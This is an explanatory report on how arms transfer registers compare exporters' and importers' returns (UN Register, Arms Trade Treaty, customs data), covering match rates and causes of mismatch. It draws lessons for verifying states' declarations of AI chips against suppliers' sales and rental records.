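# Comparing exporters' and importers' reports: what arms transfer registers teach about tracking AI chips

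## Why two reports of the same transfer are useful

Arms transfer registers are international records of the weapons that states sell to one another. The main registers ask both the seller and the buyer to report each sale, so a tank sold by one country to another should appear twice. The second report of a transfer, made by the other party, is called a mirror report. Customs statistics also record a shipment twice, once when it leaves one country and once when it enters another. Researchers who study how governments might verify agreements about AI have described a similar check for AI chips, the processors built to train and run large AI models. A state would declare its chips, and its declaration would be compared with records from the companies that sold or rented them out.

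A state's yearly submission to a register is called a return, and each line of it gives a weapon category, a partner state and a number of items. For 2017, the United States reported to the UN Register of Conventional Arms that it had sent Australia four items in the category for missiles and their launchers. Australia reported imports from the United States in the same category but wrote "Not declared" instead of a number. Wezeman (2019) pointed out in *Reporting to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms for 2017* that anyone with both returns could find the missing number.

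### The four possible results

For a given transfer, the exporter may report a number of items, *E*, and the importer may report a number, *M*. The two numbers may be equal or different, or one or both may be missing. A missing number is not the same as a reported zero, and this causes much of the difficulty in reading arms registers.

If the two numbers agree, an observer has good reason to believe that the transfer took place and was about that size, because otherwise both governments would have had to make the same mistake or tell the same lie. Agreement is weak evidence, though, if the buyer's ministry simply copied the seller's figure. It also covers only that one entry. Other shipments between the same two states may be missing from both reports, and the goods may have moved on since delivery, either by re-export (onward shipment to another country, which is often lawful) or by diversion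 (reaching a user or country other than the one approved or reported).

When the two reports give different numbers, something probably moved, and at least one entry needs explaining. Either report may be wrong, or neither. Wezeman, who works on arms transfers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives three ordinary reasons for a difference. Governments interpret the weapon categories differently, they count a transfer on different dates, and they disagree about whether a movement of weapons was a transfer at all. If a ship leaves port in December and docks in January, the same howitzers can appear under two different years without either government having misreported. A difference is therefore a reason to ask both governments about the transfer. Reconciling their reports means matching the two sets of records entry by entry and explaining whatever is left over, which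 usually requires model names and delivery dates as well as totals.

One-sided reports have several causes, some more serious than others. The United States does not report weapons that it leases or lends, because it keeps legal ownership of them, but the states that receive them often do, so the mismatch comes from how a transfer is defined. In other cases the importer filed no return that year, which leaves the exporter's report unchecked. It is more serious if the importer filed a nil return, a formal statement that it had no transfers to report, because the two governments then contradict each other. A one-sided report can still be useful. Wezeman notes that France's return for 2017 listed more than 600 armoured combat vehicles for nine countries, with numbers that no other public source had given. However, an observer who has only the exporter's report cannot check its numbers.

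When neither side reports a transfer, comparing their returns cannot reveal it. Russia delivered at least four T-72B3 tanks to Belarus in 2017, and neither state put them in its return, although the delivery was public knowledge by the middle of that year. In the same year Russia sent Egypt up to 15 MiG-29M combat aircraft and up to 15 Ka-52 attack helicopters. The manufacturer and the Russian presidential office both spoke of the deliveries, but Russia left them out of its return and Egypt filed no return. Wezeman does not know the reasons for such omissions, but lists clerical error, miscommunication and an agreement between the two parties to stay silent as possibilities. Comparing reports exposes one party's omission only if the other has some reason, or at least a routine, to report. If both gain from silence, only a third source can reveal the transfer.

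### Three kinds of record

The UN Register grew out of the Gulf War of 1991, fought against an Iraq that had armed itself through a decade of imports. In a written answer in Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament, the Prime Minister, John Major, said that he had proposed a register of arms sales on 8 April of that year so that other states could monitor and control an excessive build-up by any one country. A United Nations group of experts finished a study in July, in which it observed that some build-ups feed on misperception, because governments do not know what their neighbours are buying. The General Assembly created the Register that December. It asked states to report each year how many items they had imported and exported in seven categories, and the first returns, covering 1992, were due in April 1993. The definitions in the UN General Assembly's *Transparency in Armaments*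 (1991) set these limits:

| Category | What counted in 1991 |
|---|---|
| Battle tanks | At least 16.5 tonnes unladen, with a direct-fire main gun of at least 75 mm |
| Armoured combat vehicles | Able to carry four or more infantrymen, or armed with a weapon of at least 20 mm or an anti-tank missile launcher |
| Large-calibre artillery | Guns, howitzers, mortars and rocket systems of 100 mm and above |
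| Combat aircraft | Fixed-wing or variable-geometry aircraft armed to engage targets |
| Attack helicopters | Equipped for guided weapons, with an integrated fire control and aiming system |
| Warships | At least 850 tonnes, armed or equipped for military use |
| Missiles and missile systems | Range of at least 25 km, together with the vehicles and devices that launch them |

States chose these weapons because an attacker needs them, and the Register's declared purpose was to prevent "excessive and destabilizing" accumulations. It sets no ceilings. Chalmers and Greene's *The Development of the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms* describes it as a transparency regime whose supporters hope that openness will create pressure for restraint. Reports can be compared because each must name the supplying state for imports and the recipient for exports. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs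 (UNODA), which runs the Register, now lists armed drones alongside combat aircraft and attack helicopters, and also asks for small arms and light weapons. It counts 175 states that have reported at least once, but reporting is voluntary and far fewer do so in any one year. According to UNODA's *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026), 75 filed in 2025, up from 71 the year before. States may also report their military holdings and the weapons they buy from their own factories. Those figures can't be checked against another state's report, because they don't describe transfers between states.

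The Arms Trade Treaty, or ATT, turned much of this into a legal duty. It entered into force in December 2014, and Article 13 requires each party to report its arms exports and imports of the previous calendar year by 31 May (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Arms Trade Treaty*, 2015). The treaty covers the Register's seven categories plus small arms and light weapons, and a party may not define the seven more narrowly than the Register did when the treaty took effect. Parties may report either authorized exports, which a government has licensed whether or not the goods have moved, or actual exports, which have been delivered. They may also leave out information that is commercially sensitive or bears on national security. Article 12 requires a party to record its export licences or its deliveries but only encourages it to record what arrives. Parties sent the first annual reports in 2016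 (Stimson Center, 2025). By late August 2026, the ATT had 118 parties, and 70 of the 115 that owed a report for 2025 had sent one (Nijs, *Status of Reporting*, ATT Secretariat presentation, 2026). The public cannot see 30 percent of those reports. Many parties also let the secretariat pass their ATT report on to the UN Register, so a state's two returns are often the same document and cannot be used to check each other.

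Customs statistics are much older and cover almost everything that crosses a border. A trader, or a broker acting for it, declares each shipment to the customs office, giving its value, its quantity or weight, the partner country and an HS code, which classifies the goods under the international Harmonized System. Governments publish totals of these declarations by product and country, and economists have long compared one country's export totals with its partner's import totals. The data come from companies with a shipment to clear and perhaps a duty to pay, whereas arms returns come from ministries. The codes were designed for trade, so a single code may cover products that a military planner or an AI regulator would need to tell apart.

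### Who makes, buys and rents out AI chips

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, passes through several companies before anyone uses it. Nvidia, an American firm, designs the best-known ones but has no advanced factories. AMD sells competing designs, Google and Amazon design chips largely for their own data centers, and Huawei designs them in China. Most of these firms pay a contract manufacturer, usually TSMC in Taiwan, to make the silicon. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, estimates that TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the memory. Server makers such as Foxconn, Quanta, Dell and Supermicro then mount the finished chips in servers, often eight in each, and ship the servers to a data center.

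The largest buyers of AI chips are the big American technology companies, including Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. Smaller cloud firms, AI developers, universities and governments also buy them. Many of these owners are cloud providers, which rent out computing power by the hour over the internet. The customer may be on another continent, so a developer can train a model on thousands of chips without importing any. Because chips differ greatly in speed, analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (released in 2022) that would supply the same computing power.

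Each step produces paperwork. TSMC knows how many wafers it processed for a customer, Nvidia knows which firm bought the finished chips, the server maker knows where it sent the machines, and the cloud provider knows who pays for their use. But no single company necessarily sees the whole route. For example, Nvidia's direct customer may be a server maker in Taiwan whose machines go to a data center in a third country. A producing state, meaning one where AI chips are made or whose companies design and sell them, can in principle require every firm under its jurisdiction to report what it knows.

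### Compute declarations and suppliers' reports

If governments one day agree to limit or monitor the most powerful AI systems, they will need to know how much computing power, or compute, each party has. A compute declaration is a state's report to other states or a treaty body of the AI chips and data centers on its territory. Compute is attractive to count because, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board argues, chips are physical objects made by very few companies, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose locating chips at a starting date, through states' own reports and inspections or by monitoring fabrication plants, and then keeping watch over them. They prefer following chips through the supply chain to searching for secret data centers, partly because hidden sites may be hard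 to find and partly because developers may learn to spread one training run across many small sites.

A state that intends to cheat will not declare everything, so its declaration needs a check. Reports from chipmakers, server makers and cloud providers on what they sold or rented out, and to whom, would serve as the mirror report. If a country declared 200,000 chips while suppliers' records showed 300,000 delivered there, the other parties would have a specific gap to ask about. The main advantage of supplier reports is that they need the seller's help but not that of the buyer's government. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, distinguishes unilateral techniques such as satellite imagery, which need no help from the state under scrutiny, from cooperative ones, which do. Supplier reports fall between the two. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes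 a related idea in which developers would notify an authority before training a highly capable model, and cloud providers would verify the notification before granting access to the hardware. It compares the providers' role to that of banks, which must verify their customers' identities to prevent money laundering.

The parallel with arms registers is imperfect in two ways. First, registers mainly count what moved in a given year, while a compute declaration would count what a country has. Checking a declaration against sales reports would therefore require adding up years of sales and subtracting the chips that had since broken, been retired or left the country. The Register's nearest equivalent to such a declaration is its optional figure for military holdings. Second, the other report would come from a company rather than a state, and the company's home government may be a party to the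 agreement with its own chips to declare.

As of October 2026, no treaty obliges states to declare their AI chips or data centers to other states, and the UN Register has no category for them. Scher and Thiergart write about agreements that governments may want in future, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board says computer scientists are still discussing the notification scheme it presents. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not yet verify rules on what data centers compute, but that about five years of serious effort might change that.

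## How often exporters and importers agree in the UN Register

Researchers have compared exporters' and importers' returns to the UN Register several times since the 1990s, and each time they found more mismatches than matches. Wezeman's 2019 comparison of the returns for 2017 is the most detailed, and nobody seems to have published a later one.

### Matching the returns for 2017

By mid-March 2019, 48 states had filed a return for 2017, of which 29 listed exports and 30 listed imports. Wezeman broke these returns into lines. Poland, for example, filled four lines in the battle tank category: 23 items for Czechia, three for Germany, one for the United States, and seven more for the United States on a separate line because they were a different item. Exporters filled 306 lines in total and importers filled 83.

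He then set aside the lines that did not belong in the Register because they covered weapons outside the seven categories, covered weapons for non-military use such as museum exhibits, or gave the wrong number of items. He also moved a few lines that governments had put in the wrong category. Six Italian export lines also dropped out because Italy had given a total for each category without naming the buyers.

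Wezeman put the lines whose partner state had filed no return in a separate group, since they could have no counterpart. That left 81 export lines and 53 import lines to compare. He accepted a pair as a match if both sides reported the same weapon and their numbers differed by no more than 25 percent, as with 20 tanks and 24. He also accepted pairs in which one or both governments had not described the weapon, if the numbers in the category were about the same.

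| Returns for 2017 | Export lines | Import lines |
|---|---|---|
| All lines | 306 | 83 |
| Outside the categories, non-military or mistaken | 78 | 23 |
| No partner named (Italy) | 6 | 0 |
| Partner filed no return | 141 | 7 |
| Partner filed, but no match | 61 | 33 |
| Partner filed, and the lines match | 20 | 20 |

Exporters listed 81 deliveries to states that also filed a return, while importers listed 53 from such states. Twenty transfers appeared in both sets of returns, which is 25 percent of the export lines and 38 percent of the import lines. If exporters and importers had been equally thorough, the two totals would have been close.

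Another of Wezeman's counts supports the same conclusion. Exporters named 86 states as recipients. Of these, 33 filed a return, and 15 of the 33 declared no imports. Some of the 15 were probably right, since a state that received only an old aircraft for a museum has nothing to declare. Importers named 27 suppliers, of which 21 filed, and only two of those declared no exports.

Neither rate is the share of all transfers between filing states that both governments confirmed. If each line stands for one transfer, that share is between 18 and 25 percent, depending on how many unmatched lines describe the same transfer with numbers too far apart to pass the test. If none do, the two sides listed 114 different transfers and agreed on 18 percent of them. If all 33 unmatched import lines have a partner among the 61 unmatched export lines, there were 81 transfers and the two sides agreed on 25 percent.

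These rates come from a fairly generous test. Outside the missile category, the matched export lines total 141 items and the matched import lines 204, so some pairs must differ by more than 25 percent. Missiles also distort any count by items. The matched export lines cover 6,061 of the 24,524 items that exporters reported, but 5,920 of these were missiles or launchers. In the other six categories, the matched lines cover only 141 of the 4,601 items that exporters reported, although that total includes everything sent to states that filed nothing. No matched pair includes an attack helicopter or warship, although exporters reported 154 helicopters and 19 warships, and importers reported 11 helicopters and two warships.

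### Counts for earlier years

For transfers in 2014, Wezeman's institute, SIPRI (2015), found 50 cases in which both the exporter and the importer had filed a return. The two returns agreed exactly in five cases and gave different numbers in six. In the other 39, only one government reported the transfer. Both governments therefore reported the transfer in 22 percent of cases, close to the result for 2017.

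Unlike the published figures for 2017, this count separates wrong numbers from missing entries. When two governments disagreed about a transfer in 2014, it was usually because one had not listed it, and seldom because they reported different sizes. The count has a small base, though, because SIPRI made it in September 2015, when Russia, China, France, Italy and Israel did not yet appear to have filed.

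The oldest counts come from Malcolm Chalmers and Owen Greene of the University of Bradford. Their *Developing the UN Register* (1997) examined transfers made in 1996. Exporters reported 152 transfers, 96 of them to states that also filed reports. The importer's entry matched in 40 of those 96 cases, a rate of 42 percent. For American exports the rate was 18 percent. The Arms Control Association's *United States Remains on Top Of UN Conventional Arms Register* (1997) put the share of 1996 transactions reported by both parties at 32 percent, but did not explain its method. Chalmers and Greene's *The UN Register of Conventional Arms* (1999) found the match rate "stuck at about 40%" for transfers in 1997, with an American rate of 24 percent.

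The fall from about 40 percent to 25 percent may reflect differences in the two teams' rules rather than a decline in accuracy. Wezeman excluded 78 export lines before making any comparisons, and by subtraction 66 of those went to states that had filed a return. Had he kept them in, the export rate would have been 14 percent. Chalmers and Greene did not state what they excluded or how close two numbers had to be to count as a match. Still, the rate was low when states were most enthusiastic about reporting, and it remained low two decades later.

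Some mismatches in the 1990s were large. Hungary reported importing 100 T-72M1 tanks from Belarus in 1996, but Belarus reported no exports to Hungary in that year or any earlier one. Hungary also reported importing 520 missiles and launchers from Russia, and Pakistan reported importing 526 from the United States, but according to the Arms Control Association, neither exporter had declared them. Turkmenistan reported exporting 1,271 weapons to Russia, including 530 tanks and 134 combat aircraft, but Russia reported none of them. Chalmers and Greene suspected that Turkmenistan had listed the weapons it owned in the space meant for exports.

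Governments can settle such differences when they want to. For 1997, South Africa reported selling two Impala ground-attack aircraft to Cameroon, while Cameroon reported buying six. South Africa checked its records, found its own mistake and sent the United Nations a correction. Chalmers and Greene judged that mismatches were rarely intended to mislead.

Chalmers and Greene were more suspicious of consistently perfect agreement, which they thought might mean that governments had settled their answers beforehand. Iran's returns, for example, had always exactly matched what its suppliers had already submitted. A group of government experts that reviewed the Register for the United Nations (2003) recommended that states consult each other before filing, to prevent mismatches. Consultation would remove clerical errors, but the resulting higher match rate would not prove that the data were better.

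### Silence and contradiction

Among the export lines for 2017, missing returns were a more common problem than conflicting ones. Of the 306 lines, 153 went to states that filed no return. The table shows 141, apparently because Wezeman had already set aside the other 12 as outside the Register. Only 11 of the 83 import lines named a supplier that had not filed.

Missing reports and conflicting reports can look alike in a summary. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Retains Top Spot in Latest UN Conventional Arms Register* gives the totals for 1997, when exporters reported 7,808 weapons and importers 4,504. Exporters reported sending 3,172 weapons to the Middle East, but states there reported receiving only 32. Much of that gap arose because most Arab governments were boycotting the Register, arguing that it should also cover weapons of mass destruction. But 1,502 of the 3,172 weapons were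 missiles and launchers that the United States reported sending to Israel, which had filed a return. Nearly half of the regional gap therefore came from a disagreement between two governments that both took part.

Participation rose until 2001 and then collapsed. Wezeman counts 124 returns for 2001 and SIPRI counts 126. The difference is probably the Cook Islands and Niue, which are not UN members. Wezeman leaves them out, but the United Nations included them in its total of 126.

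| Year covered | Returns | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 82 | Chalmers and Greene, to November 1993 |
| 1997 | 95 | Chalmers and Greene, to November 1998 |
| 2001 | 124 | Wezeman |
| 2013 | 62 | Wezeman |
| 2015 | 55 | Wezeman |
| 2016 | 45 | Wezeman |
| 2017 | 48 | Wezeman, to March 2019 |
| 2021 | 65 | Nijs, to August 2026 |
| 2023 | 72 | Nijs, to August 2026 |
| 2024 | 76 | Nijs, to August 2026 |
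| 2025 | 72 | Nijs, to August 2026 |

The totals for recent years keep growing as late returns come in. UNODA counted 65 returns in its yearbook for the 2024 cycle, which covers transfers in 2023. It reported 71 in a note of February 2026, and Nijs had counted 72 by August. In *The Case for Strengthening Transparency in Conventional Arms Transfers*, Holtom, Mensah and Nicolin (2022) reported a first count of only 37 for 2021. Part of the recovery since then comes from treaty reports that the ATT secretariat passed on, 31 for 2021 and 41 for 2025. Those 41 reports would be more than half of the Register's returns for 2025.

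Much of the earlier collapse in reporting came from states with nothing to declare. For 2001, 77 of the 126 returns were nil returns, according to the United Nations. Holtom and colleagues put the share of nil returns at 59 percent on average for 2000 to 2003 and at 10 percent for 2020. Losing these returns removes no weapons from the totals, but it makes matching harder, because an exporter's report can be checked against a nil return but not against a missing one.

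Importers with something to declare also stopped reporting, while exporters mostly continued. The United Nations (2016) found that an average of 31 states a year reported exports in 2012 to 2015, about as many as in the four years before, while the average number reporting imports fell from 42 to 27. By 2017, all of the ten largest exporters except Israel were filing, but only India, China and Australia were filing among the ten largest importers. Those nine exporters accounted for 86 percent of world exports of major arms over 2013–17, whereas the three importers accounted for 20 percent of imports.

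The check is weakest in Africa and the Middle East, where it would matter most because neighbours have reason to worry about each other's weapons. Thirty-six of the 48 returns for 2017 came from Europe, where more than three-quarters of states filed. Only one of Africa's 54 states filed, and one of the 15 in the Middle East. Wezeman calls low participation in these regions the Register's largest problem. Exporters' returns still give a picture of what those states buy, and UNODA's estimate that the Register captures about 90 percent of the trade by volume depends on them. But in most cases no importer's return exists to test them. Nobody has repeated the matching since the number of returns rose after 2021, so it is unknown whether the share of lines with a counterpart has risen too.

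### Why two filed returns disagree

Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to the mismatches. Wezeman and the earlier writers list likely reasons and document individual cases, but there is a count only for entries outside the Register's scope.

Governments interpret the categories differently, and sometimes carelessly. In its return for 2014, Ireland listed six machine guns, imported for testing, as battle tanks. The United States reported one C-130J transport aircraft for Tunisia in 2013 and one for Oman in 2014, although the plane is unarmed and so falls outside the definition. It left out two more C-130Js for the same countries and about 30 other transport planes for other buyers. SIPRI could find no reason for including the first two or excluding the rest. A buyer that followed the definition would have reported none of them, so the two American entries would have had no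 match even though both planes had arrived.

United Nations experts traced many mismatches to the lack of a common definition of a transfer, which lets governments record the same delivery in different years. For example, a country may take ownership of an aircraft at the factory and fly it home a year later. The United States did not list several F-16 fighters that it handed over to Iraq in 2014. SIPRI suggested that this may have been because they flew to Iraq only in 2015. The United States did list five old P-3B patrol aircraft for Pakistan that were probably still in the United States for upgrades. Its return for 2013 recorded 20 F-16s for Egypt, but only eight had gone when Washington suspended most military aid. The other 12 followed in mid-2015.

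If two governments date the same shipment to different years, matching one year at a time produces two mismatches, an unmatched export in one year and an unmatched import in the next. The counts described here each covered a single year, so the published rates probably overstate real disagreement. Matching over two or three years would recover these cases.

Weapons that the United States leases or lends appear only in the borrower's return, if at all. Corrections would not remove this mismatch, because both governments have followed their own rules. Temporary movements cause the reverse mismatch. Slovakia reported exporting armoured vehicles to Egypt and Czechia in 2017, but the vehicles seem to have been in Slovakia only for an overhaul. Other Central European states have reported weapons on their way to destruction, repair or resale without clearly marking them as such.

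Museum pieces and other irrelevant items made up about a quarter of the lines in both exporters' and importers' reports for 2017. Britain is the best-known source of such entries. Only two of its 35 export entries for 2014 concerned significant transfers to military users, and most of the others were ships for scrapping and aircraft or vehicles from the 1940s and 1950s for museums and collectors. British officials usually note the non-military use in the form's "Remarks" column, so analysts can remove these lines. Otherwise they would count as mismatches, since the buyer of a 1940s aircraft, for example, is often a private collection that its government has no reason to ask about.

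Some deliveries are missing from a government's return. The partner's return exposed the omission of Hungary's tanks, but other omissions came to light only because someone outside the Register had published the delivery. The United States reported the first 18 of 36 AH-64E attack helicopters for South Korea in 2016 but not the remaining 18 in 2017, and it also left out three for Indonesia. South Korea and Indonesia filed nothing for 2017. According to SIPRI, Britain did not report two frigates delivered to Oman in 2013, another delivered in 2014, or an armed patrol ship for Ireland. Ireland also left out the ship, in the same return that listed the six machine guns. The United States and Britain have open governments with large export-control offices, and the omitted items were well known, so concealment is an unlikely explanation. Poor communication between the offices that hold the records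 seems more plausible, though neither government gave a reason.

States also sometimes withhold numbers on purpose, mostly for missiles. Australia's undeclared imports for 2017, which the American return revealed, are one example. Sweden described the missile systems in one export line and one import line precisely but gave the quantity as "Classified". Both countries had also withheld quantities in earlier years, even when their trading partners published them. China reported missile exports to Pakistan with the number "Not declared", and Pakistan filed no return for that year, so the number stayed hidden. Wezeman attributes this reluctance to missiles being ammunition. The number of missiles in store often reveals more about how a country could fight than the number of launchers or aircraft does. Britain and Japan, which are otherwise among the most open states, keep the size of their missile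 stocks secret for a similar reason.

The missile category is also hard to compare because it counts missiles and launchers together. One government may report a battery as a launcher with its missiles, while another may report only the launcher. In the 1997 review, most states wanted to separate the two, but the experts could not agree on the wider package of changes that included this proposal, so it was not adopted.

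### Which causes would recur for AI chips

A well-designed form could remove several of these causes of disagreement when compute declarations are compared with supplier-side reports. Deciding whether a vehicle counts as an armoured combat vehicle takes judgement, but a chip has a manufacturer's model number, which the form could require. The form would also have to specify the unit, because a server maker may count servers and a chipmaker may count the chips inside them. Separate columns for the owner, the site and the delivery date would show which chips a company had leased and which shipments were sent in one year and delivered in the next. A minimum performance level would exclude obsolete processors and machines sent abroad for a demonstration, which are comparable to museum pieces in the arms trade.

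The Register's history suggests that improving the reporting form has limited effect. The United States first named the types of weapons it had exported in its return for 1997, and the match rate for its exports was 24 percent, up from 18 percent the year before. By 2001 almost all of the 49 states that reported transfers were describing types and models, but Wezeman found a match for only a quarter of the export lines in 2017. Descriptions help to explain a mismatch between two entries, but they don't help when one government has made no entry, which was the case in 39 of 50 comparisons in 2014.

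Errors would also have different effects in a declaration of stock than in a report of transfers. If the two sides dated a shipment differently, the discrepancy would disappear at the next declaration. An omitted delivery would keep the total wrong until someone found the omission or the chips went out of use. Leases would matter more than they do for arms, since renting out computing power is an ordinary business, and a form that covered only ownership would not show who was using the chips.

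Governments would probably withhold some numbers from a register of AI chips too. They hide missile numbers because the size of the stock reveals military capacity, and a count of AI chips might reveal what AI models a state could train or run. Suppliers also have reasons to keep customers' orders confidential. Australia's experience suggests that one party cannot keep a number secret if the other publishes it, so the parties would need to agree in advance on who may see each report. If either side could leave numbers blank, the blanks would tend to appear in the entries other governments most wanted to compare.

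The gap between exporters' and importers' reporting is perhaps the least encouraging part of the record, because a compute declaration would come from the importer, and importers' reporting to the Register has declined most. Even if suppliers' reports were nearly complete, there would be nothing to check them against where a government had filed no declaration. A legal duty to declare could change that, which is one reason to look at how the ATT has fared.

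The tolerance would also have to be tighter. A 25 percent difference between two reports of tank deliveries may be a handful of vehicles, but on a declared stock of 200,000 chips it would be 50,000, enough to fill a data center. A check that allowed such a difference would miss much of what the parties wanted to find. With a tighter tolerance, more pairs of reports would fail to match, and officials would have to reconcile each pair with the suppliers' delivery records.

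## Licences and deliveries in Arms Trade Treaty reports

The ATT partly tests whether a legal duty improves reporting, because its parties must report transfers of the same weapons that states report voluntarily to the UN Register. A larger share of states report under the treaty than to the Register. But the treaty lets each government choose whether to count licences or deliveries, so two complete and honest reports of the same sale can disagree.

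### What Article 13(3) leaves open

Under Article 13(3), each party chooses whether its annual report shows authorized transfers (licences) or actual ones (deliveries). The choice applies to imports as well as exports, and a government may choose differently for each category of arms.

Governments can also choose whether to report the number of items or their financial value. The treaty does not specify the contents of a report, but guidance that the parties endorsed in 2022 calls for at least one of these figures, together with the state that finally receives or originally sends the items. Stohl and Bramlett (2025) explain in *Ten Years of ATT Reporting*, a review for the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, that reporting values lets governments protect sensitive information without leaving the entry out.

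The article does not define the "commercially sensitive or national security information" that governments may omit, and governments need not disclose that they have left something out. The recommended form has a box for disclosing omissions, but using the form is also voluntary.

Governments can often report licences more easily than deliveries, because they issue licences themselves but learn of deliveries from exporting companies or customs. According to the Council of the EU (2026), the EU's online database of arms exports has licence data from every member state, but delivery data only from those that report them. Licence data show which sales a government approved, which helps in judging whether it applied the treaty's rules, while delivery data show how many weapons the buyer has gained, which matters more to the buyer's neighbours.

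### One contract, several figures

Suppose a government licenses the export of 60 armoured vehicles in year 1, at $2 million each. The manufacturer delivers 10 in year 2, 20 in year 3 and 30 in year 4. The treaty would permit any row in this table as a report of the sale, except perhaps the average, which it does not mention.

| Report | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exporter, authorized, number | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
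| Exporter, authorized, value | $120m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exporter, actual, number | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Exporter, actual, value | 0 | $20m | $40m | $60m |
| Exporter, licence averaged over four years | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Exporter, number withheld | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| Importer, authorized, number | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Importer, actual, number | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |

An observer who compares the two governments' numbers year by year gets the following differences, with the importer's number subtracted from the exporter's.

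| Exporter reports | Importer reports | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | Actual | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Authorized | Authorized | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Authorized | Actual | +60 | −10 | −20 | −30 |
| Actual | Authorized | −60 | +10 | +20 | +30 |
| Average | Actual | +15 | +5 | −5 | −15 |

If the exporter reports licences and the importer reports deliveries, the importer appears to have concealed 60 vehicles in year 1, and the exporter appears to have concealed some in each later year. The totals are equal after four years, but to reconcile the reports an observer would have to know that all the entries concern one contract. Even the second row assumes that the importing government authorized the purchase in the same year.

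The totals may also differ over a longer period. Germany notes in its report that its licences set maximum quantities, may last more than a year and may be extended. If the buyer cancelled the last 30 vehicles, the licence would still show 60. If the licence expired at the end of year 2 and the government issued a new one for the remaining 50 vehicles, the two licences would add up to 110 vehicles for a sale of 60.

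British "open" licences allow unlimited deliveries and carry no financial value, according to *Arms Exports 2023* (2025), a report by the Campaign Against Arms Trade. The group, which opposes arms exports, estimates that companies use open licences for roughly half of British arms exports. The Ministry of Defence's *UK Defence Export Statistics* instead record the full value of an order when the contract is signed, so the whole $120 million would appear in the year of signing, whatever the dates of the licence and the deliveries.

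### The British Typhoons

Britain's return to the UN Register for 2014, the last year before ATT reporting began, listed eight Typhoon combat aircraft for Saudi Arabia. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, told investors in its *Preliminary Announcement 2014* that it had delivered "a further 11" to the kingdom that year under a contract for 72. SIPRI found the explanation in another British government statement, which said that Britain reported a yearly average based on multi-year export licences to the Register, rather than actual deliveries.

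The figure of eight aircraft is an average, like the row of 15s in the example. It may be accurate over the life of the licences, but in 2014 it was three below the manufacturer's figure of 11, a difference of 27 percent. That exceeds the 25 percent allowed by Wezeman's test, so the two reports would have counted as a mismatch even if Saudi Arabia had reported receiving 11.

Saudi Arabia has never filed a return with the Register, according to SIPRI, so the announcement by BAE Systems took the place of an importer's report. The company had its own reason to publish the number, since deliveries bring in revenue and investors follow them. It also reported continuing deliveries of Storm Shadow cruise missiles to Saudi Arabia in 2013, but did not say how many. Britain had never listed these missiles in any return.

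British ATT reports have been no easier to compare. For 2015, Britain reported exporting two combat aircraft, 15 attack helicopters and ten missile launchers to Italy, without indicating whether it had delivered them or only licensed them. Italy reported actual imports, and the only major weapons it listed were combat aircraft and missiles from the United States. Bales and Mutschler (2016), in *After the First Annual Reports to the Arms Trade Treaty*, could not tell whether the British weapons had yet to arrive or Italy had left them out. In its report for 2024, Britain said its data covered both actual and authorized transfers, but did not mark which were which.

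### Which figures governments report

Stohl and Bramlett examined the 50 reports for 2024 that were public by 5 October 2025. Most governments reported deliveries, but a sizeable minority reported licences, mixed the two or did not specify which they reported.

| Reports for 2024 | States reporting | Authorized | Actual | Both | Not specified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exports of major weapons | 22 | 4 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
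| Imports of major weapons | 23 | 3 | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| Exports of small arms and light weapons | 35 | 10 | 17 | 6 | 2 |
| Imports of small arms and light weapons | 44 | 8 | 27 | 5 | 4 |

These counts give a rough idea of how often exporters' and importers' reports could be compared. For a randomly chosen exporter and importer of major weapons, there is a 38 percent chance that both reported deliveries and a 2 percent chance that both reported licences. In the other 60 percent of pairs, the two sides reported different kinds of figures, or the kind is uncertain for at least one of them. Real trading partners are not random pairs, so the true share of comparable reports may be higher or lower.

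For 2015, Bales and Mutschler found that 21 states reported actual exports of major weapons and five reported authorized ones, while others combined the two or did not specify. Control Arms, the coalition that publishes the yearly ATT Monitor, noted some improvement in *Transparency and Reporting* (2026), its statement to the treaty's 2026 conference. More states distinguished licences from deliveries in their reports for 2024 than in those for 2023.

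Some governments also mix licences and deliveries within one report. Germany reported deliveries of major weapons but licences for small arms. Denmark gave separate quantities for licences and deliveries in its entry for armoured vehicles. Belgium marked each of its lines for major weapons as authorized or actual. The Danish and Belgian reports can be compared with a partner's report of either licences or deliveries, but Mexico's cannot, because Mexico marked every small arms export as both and gave no breakdown.

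Reporting values instead of numbers of items causes less trouble, since 27 of the 35 states that reported exports gave numbers and the other eight gave some combination of the two. No state reported its imports by value alone. Missing partners are a larger obstacle, because an observer can't match an entry with another state's report if the entry doesn't name that state. Costa Rica, Guyana, Iceland, Mexico and Panama did not name the exporting state for any of their imports, and Botswana wrote "various". Norway listed "multiple states" as the buyers of several of its major weapons.

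The Czech Republic left out all imports from other EU members, explaining that these appear in the other members' export reports. This would lose no information if every export report were complete, but it leaves no Czech report to compare with the seller's, so an error in the seller's report would stay hidden. Britain reported no arms imports for 2015 to 2021 and first included small arms in its import figures for 2024, although it had been among the ten largest small-arms importers in the late 2010s.

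Fifteen of the 50 governments acknowledged withholding sensitive information. At least five of them, Australia, Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands and Poland, withheld details of weapons for Ukraine. Poland left out its donations. The Netherlands reported exporting F-16 fighters but not how many, and Australia gave the value of armed drones but not the quantity. The omissions have an obvious military reason, and they affect some of the most closely watched transfers of the period.

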